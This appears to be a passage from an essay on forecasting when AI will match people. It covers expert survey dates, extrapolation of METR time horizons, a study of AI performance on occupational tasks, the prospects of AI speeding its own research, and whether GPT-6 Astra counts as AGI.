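Of the 103 respondents, 52.4% said that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66% thought AGI existed or would arrive within five years, at least 19 respondents must have chosen both. Evidently, some people who think AGI needs a breakthrough don't expect a long wait.

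| Source | Who answered | Event | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio, on AI Impacts | AI researchers, December 2024 | HLMI | 2042 |
| Portfolio, on AI Impacts | AI researchers, December 2024 | Full automation of labour | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Experts, spring 2026 | Panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
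| AI Futures Project | People forecasting progress in 2025 | AI better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Playtech, on Cybernews | 103 researchers, October 2026 | AI as good as a trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks | 2029–2031 |

### Extending the trend in time horizons

Another way to forecast is to measure how fast AI is improving and assume that it will continue. The most widely used measurements for this are METR's time horizons. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then has a model attempt the same tasks repeatedly. It fits a curve to the results:

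Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon (the length of task at which it succeeds half the time), and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The early version of Claude Mythos Preview that METR tested had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, but the Forecasting Research Institute gives its 80% horizon as only three hours and six minutes. If the 50% horizon (*h*) is exactly 16 hours, the slope of the success curve (*b*) is about 0.85, and the model would succeed 95% of the time only on tasks that take a person about half an hour or less. How close the model seems to replacing a programmer therefore depends on how many failures the employer will tolerate.

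To extend the trend, one needs to know how often the horizon doubles:

Time needed = doubling time × log₂(target length ÷ current length)

The horizon must double about 1.4 times to go from 3.1 hours to eight. The table starts from 8 May 2026, when METR published this result, and assumes two possible rates of growth. The slower rate, one doubling every seven months, is about what the institute's experts implied in their forecast of the horizon for the end of 2026.

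| Length of task at 80% success | Doublings needed | If it doubles every four months | If it doubles every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1.4 | October 2026 | February 2027 |
| A month's work (167 hours) | 5.8 | April 2028 | September 2029 |
| A year's work (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | June 2029 | October 2031 |

The same experts gave an even chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030. To get there from 3.1 hours, the horizon would have to double only about every three years. Their date now looks too late, as many of them answered before METR published the Mythos result, which nearly reached their end-of-year forecast more than seven months early.

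The lower rows are much less reliable. METR doesn't trust its own measurements above 16 hours, and its tasks have clear goals and automatic marking. In a year-long project, the goal may change and the person who asked for the work may leave.

### Why the trend may not apply to jokes or lies

The time a task takes people doesn't determine how hard it is for a machine. People can write a cartoon caption in five minutes, but a model with an 80% horizon of three hours (it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take people that long) still hasn't mastered captions. A short joke isn't an easier version of a long one, and professional comedians' advantage over the public has little to do with how long either spends writing.

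Lie detection fits even less well, because METR can only time people on tasks they can do, and unaided people do little better than guessing when they judge whether a stranger's statement is true. More time wouldn't give them evidence that the statement doesn't contain. Programmers can also give a model thousands of practice problems with checkable answers, but verified lies are scarce and audiences disagree about jokes.

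The trend is directly relevant to troubleshooting software, since finding bugs is much of what METR measures, but it is little help in predicting when AI will be able to troubleshoot a machine in a factory.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) is a better guide to work outside software. Mertens and colleagues collected more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged how well AI did over 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The improvement was gradual and spread across many kinds of work. Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030 if it continues.

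A rough calculation is consistent with them. As the success rate rose from 60% to 70% over 15 months, the odds of success improved from 1.5:1 to about 2.3:1, a factor of 1.56. If the odds keep improving at that rate, they will reach about 12.5:1 by the middle of 2030, a success rate of 93%.

But success here means work of "minimally sufficient quality". A joke that an editor would accept for a staff newsletter might meet that standard, whereas AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it would have to write better jokes than 90% of professionals. Mertens and colleagues also chose tasks that a language model could attempt in text, which excludes a sarcastic telephone call and most repairs. Their projection supports an early date for adequate written work much more strongly than it supports one for HLMI.

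### Could AI speed up its own development?

People who expect general competence within a few years often argue that AI will take over AI research, so that each improvement makes the next one come faster. If so, extending past trends would give dates that are too late.

AI researchers doubted a strong version of this argument in 2016, before language models could write useful code. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that 29% of them thought the argument for an "intelligence explosion" was likely to be broadly correct, while 50% thought it unlikely.

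*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked for the chance of fitting six years of progress, equal to that from 2018 to 2024, into two. Experts in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters 8%. Estimates rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. (As the experts had already said 20%, this presumably refers to the superforecasters.)

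Fitting six years into two means going three times as fast, which is hard if some of the work can't speed up. Suppose 40% of the time in AI research is spent waiting for experiments to finish. Even if AI did everything else instantly, research would go only 2.5 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.4). If waiting took 20% of the time and AI did the rest ten times as fast, research would go about 3.6 times as fast. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much of the time is spent waiting and whether better AI can reduce the number of experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it can take a long time to learn whether a new idea has improved a model, and that researchers also have to deal with ambiguous goals. It calls the current evidence mixed.

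Faster AI research would probably help machines match people sooner at repairing software and writing jokes. It would help less with lie detection, because even a brilliant automated researcher would still have to establish who had lied, with few verified examples and sometimes no evidence at all.

Those who expect later dates also argue that because HLMI must be able to do "every task", it can't arrive until machines have mastered the hardest ability, whether that is manual skill, learning on the job or something nobody has thought to test. They can accept that AI is improving very quickly at software and still believe that HLMI is decades away. I find this persuasive about HLMI, but it is no reason to expect a long wait for any particular ability.

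### Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?

When GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that it might mark the start of the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the claim, but it isn't absurd, given how quickly the best models have improved at the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3.

Whether the claim is true depends on the definition of AGI. There is a good case that Astra meets the one Cybernews used, which requires only that a system perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person. The 23 researchers who told Cybernews that AGI exists may have had Astra in mind, although the poll didn't ask about particular models. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* takes their answers as a sign that researchers still disagree about what AGI means and how far it has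 developed.

Astra isn't HLMI, because a language model can't fit a pump or fold a shirt. Nobody has shown that it meets the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. Showing this would require comparing it with strong professionals in every desk job, and no such comparison appears to exist for comedy writers or fraud investigators. In Incident-Arena, the test of repairing live computer services, Astra failed about a third of the time even at its best setting.

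The dispute is about facts as well as definitions. People who accept the institute's definition could still disagree about whether Astra would outperform nine in ten accountants over a year, including on work that requires remembering what a client said months earlier. Trials in real jobs could settle that. The institute's panel last gave its AGI forecasts in May, four months before Astra's release, so its next forecasts should show whether the model has changed many experts' minds.
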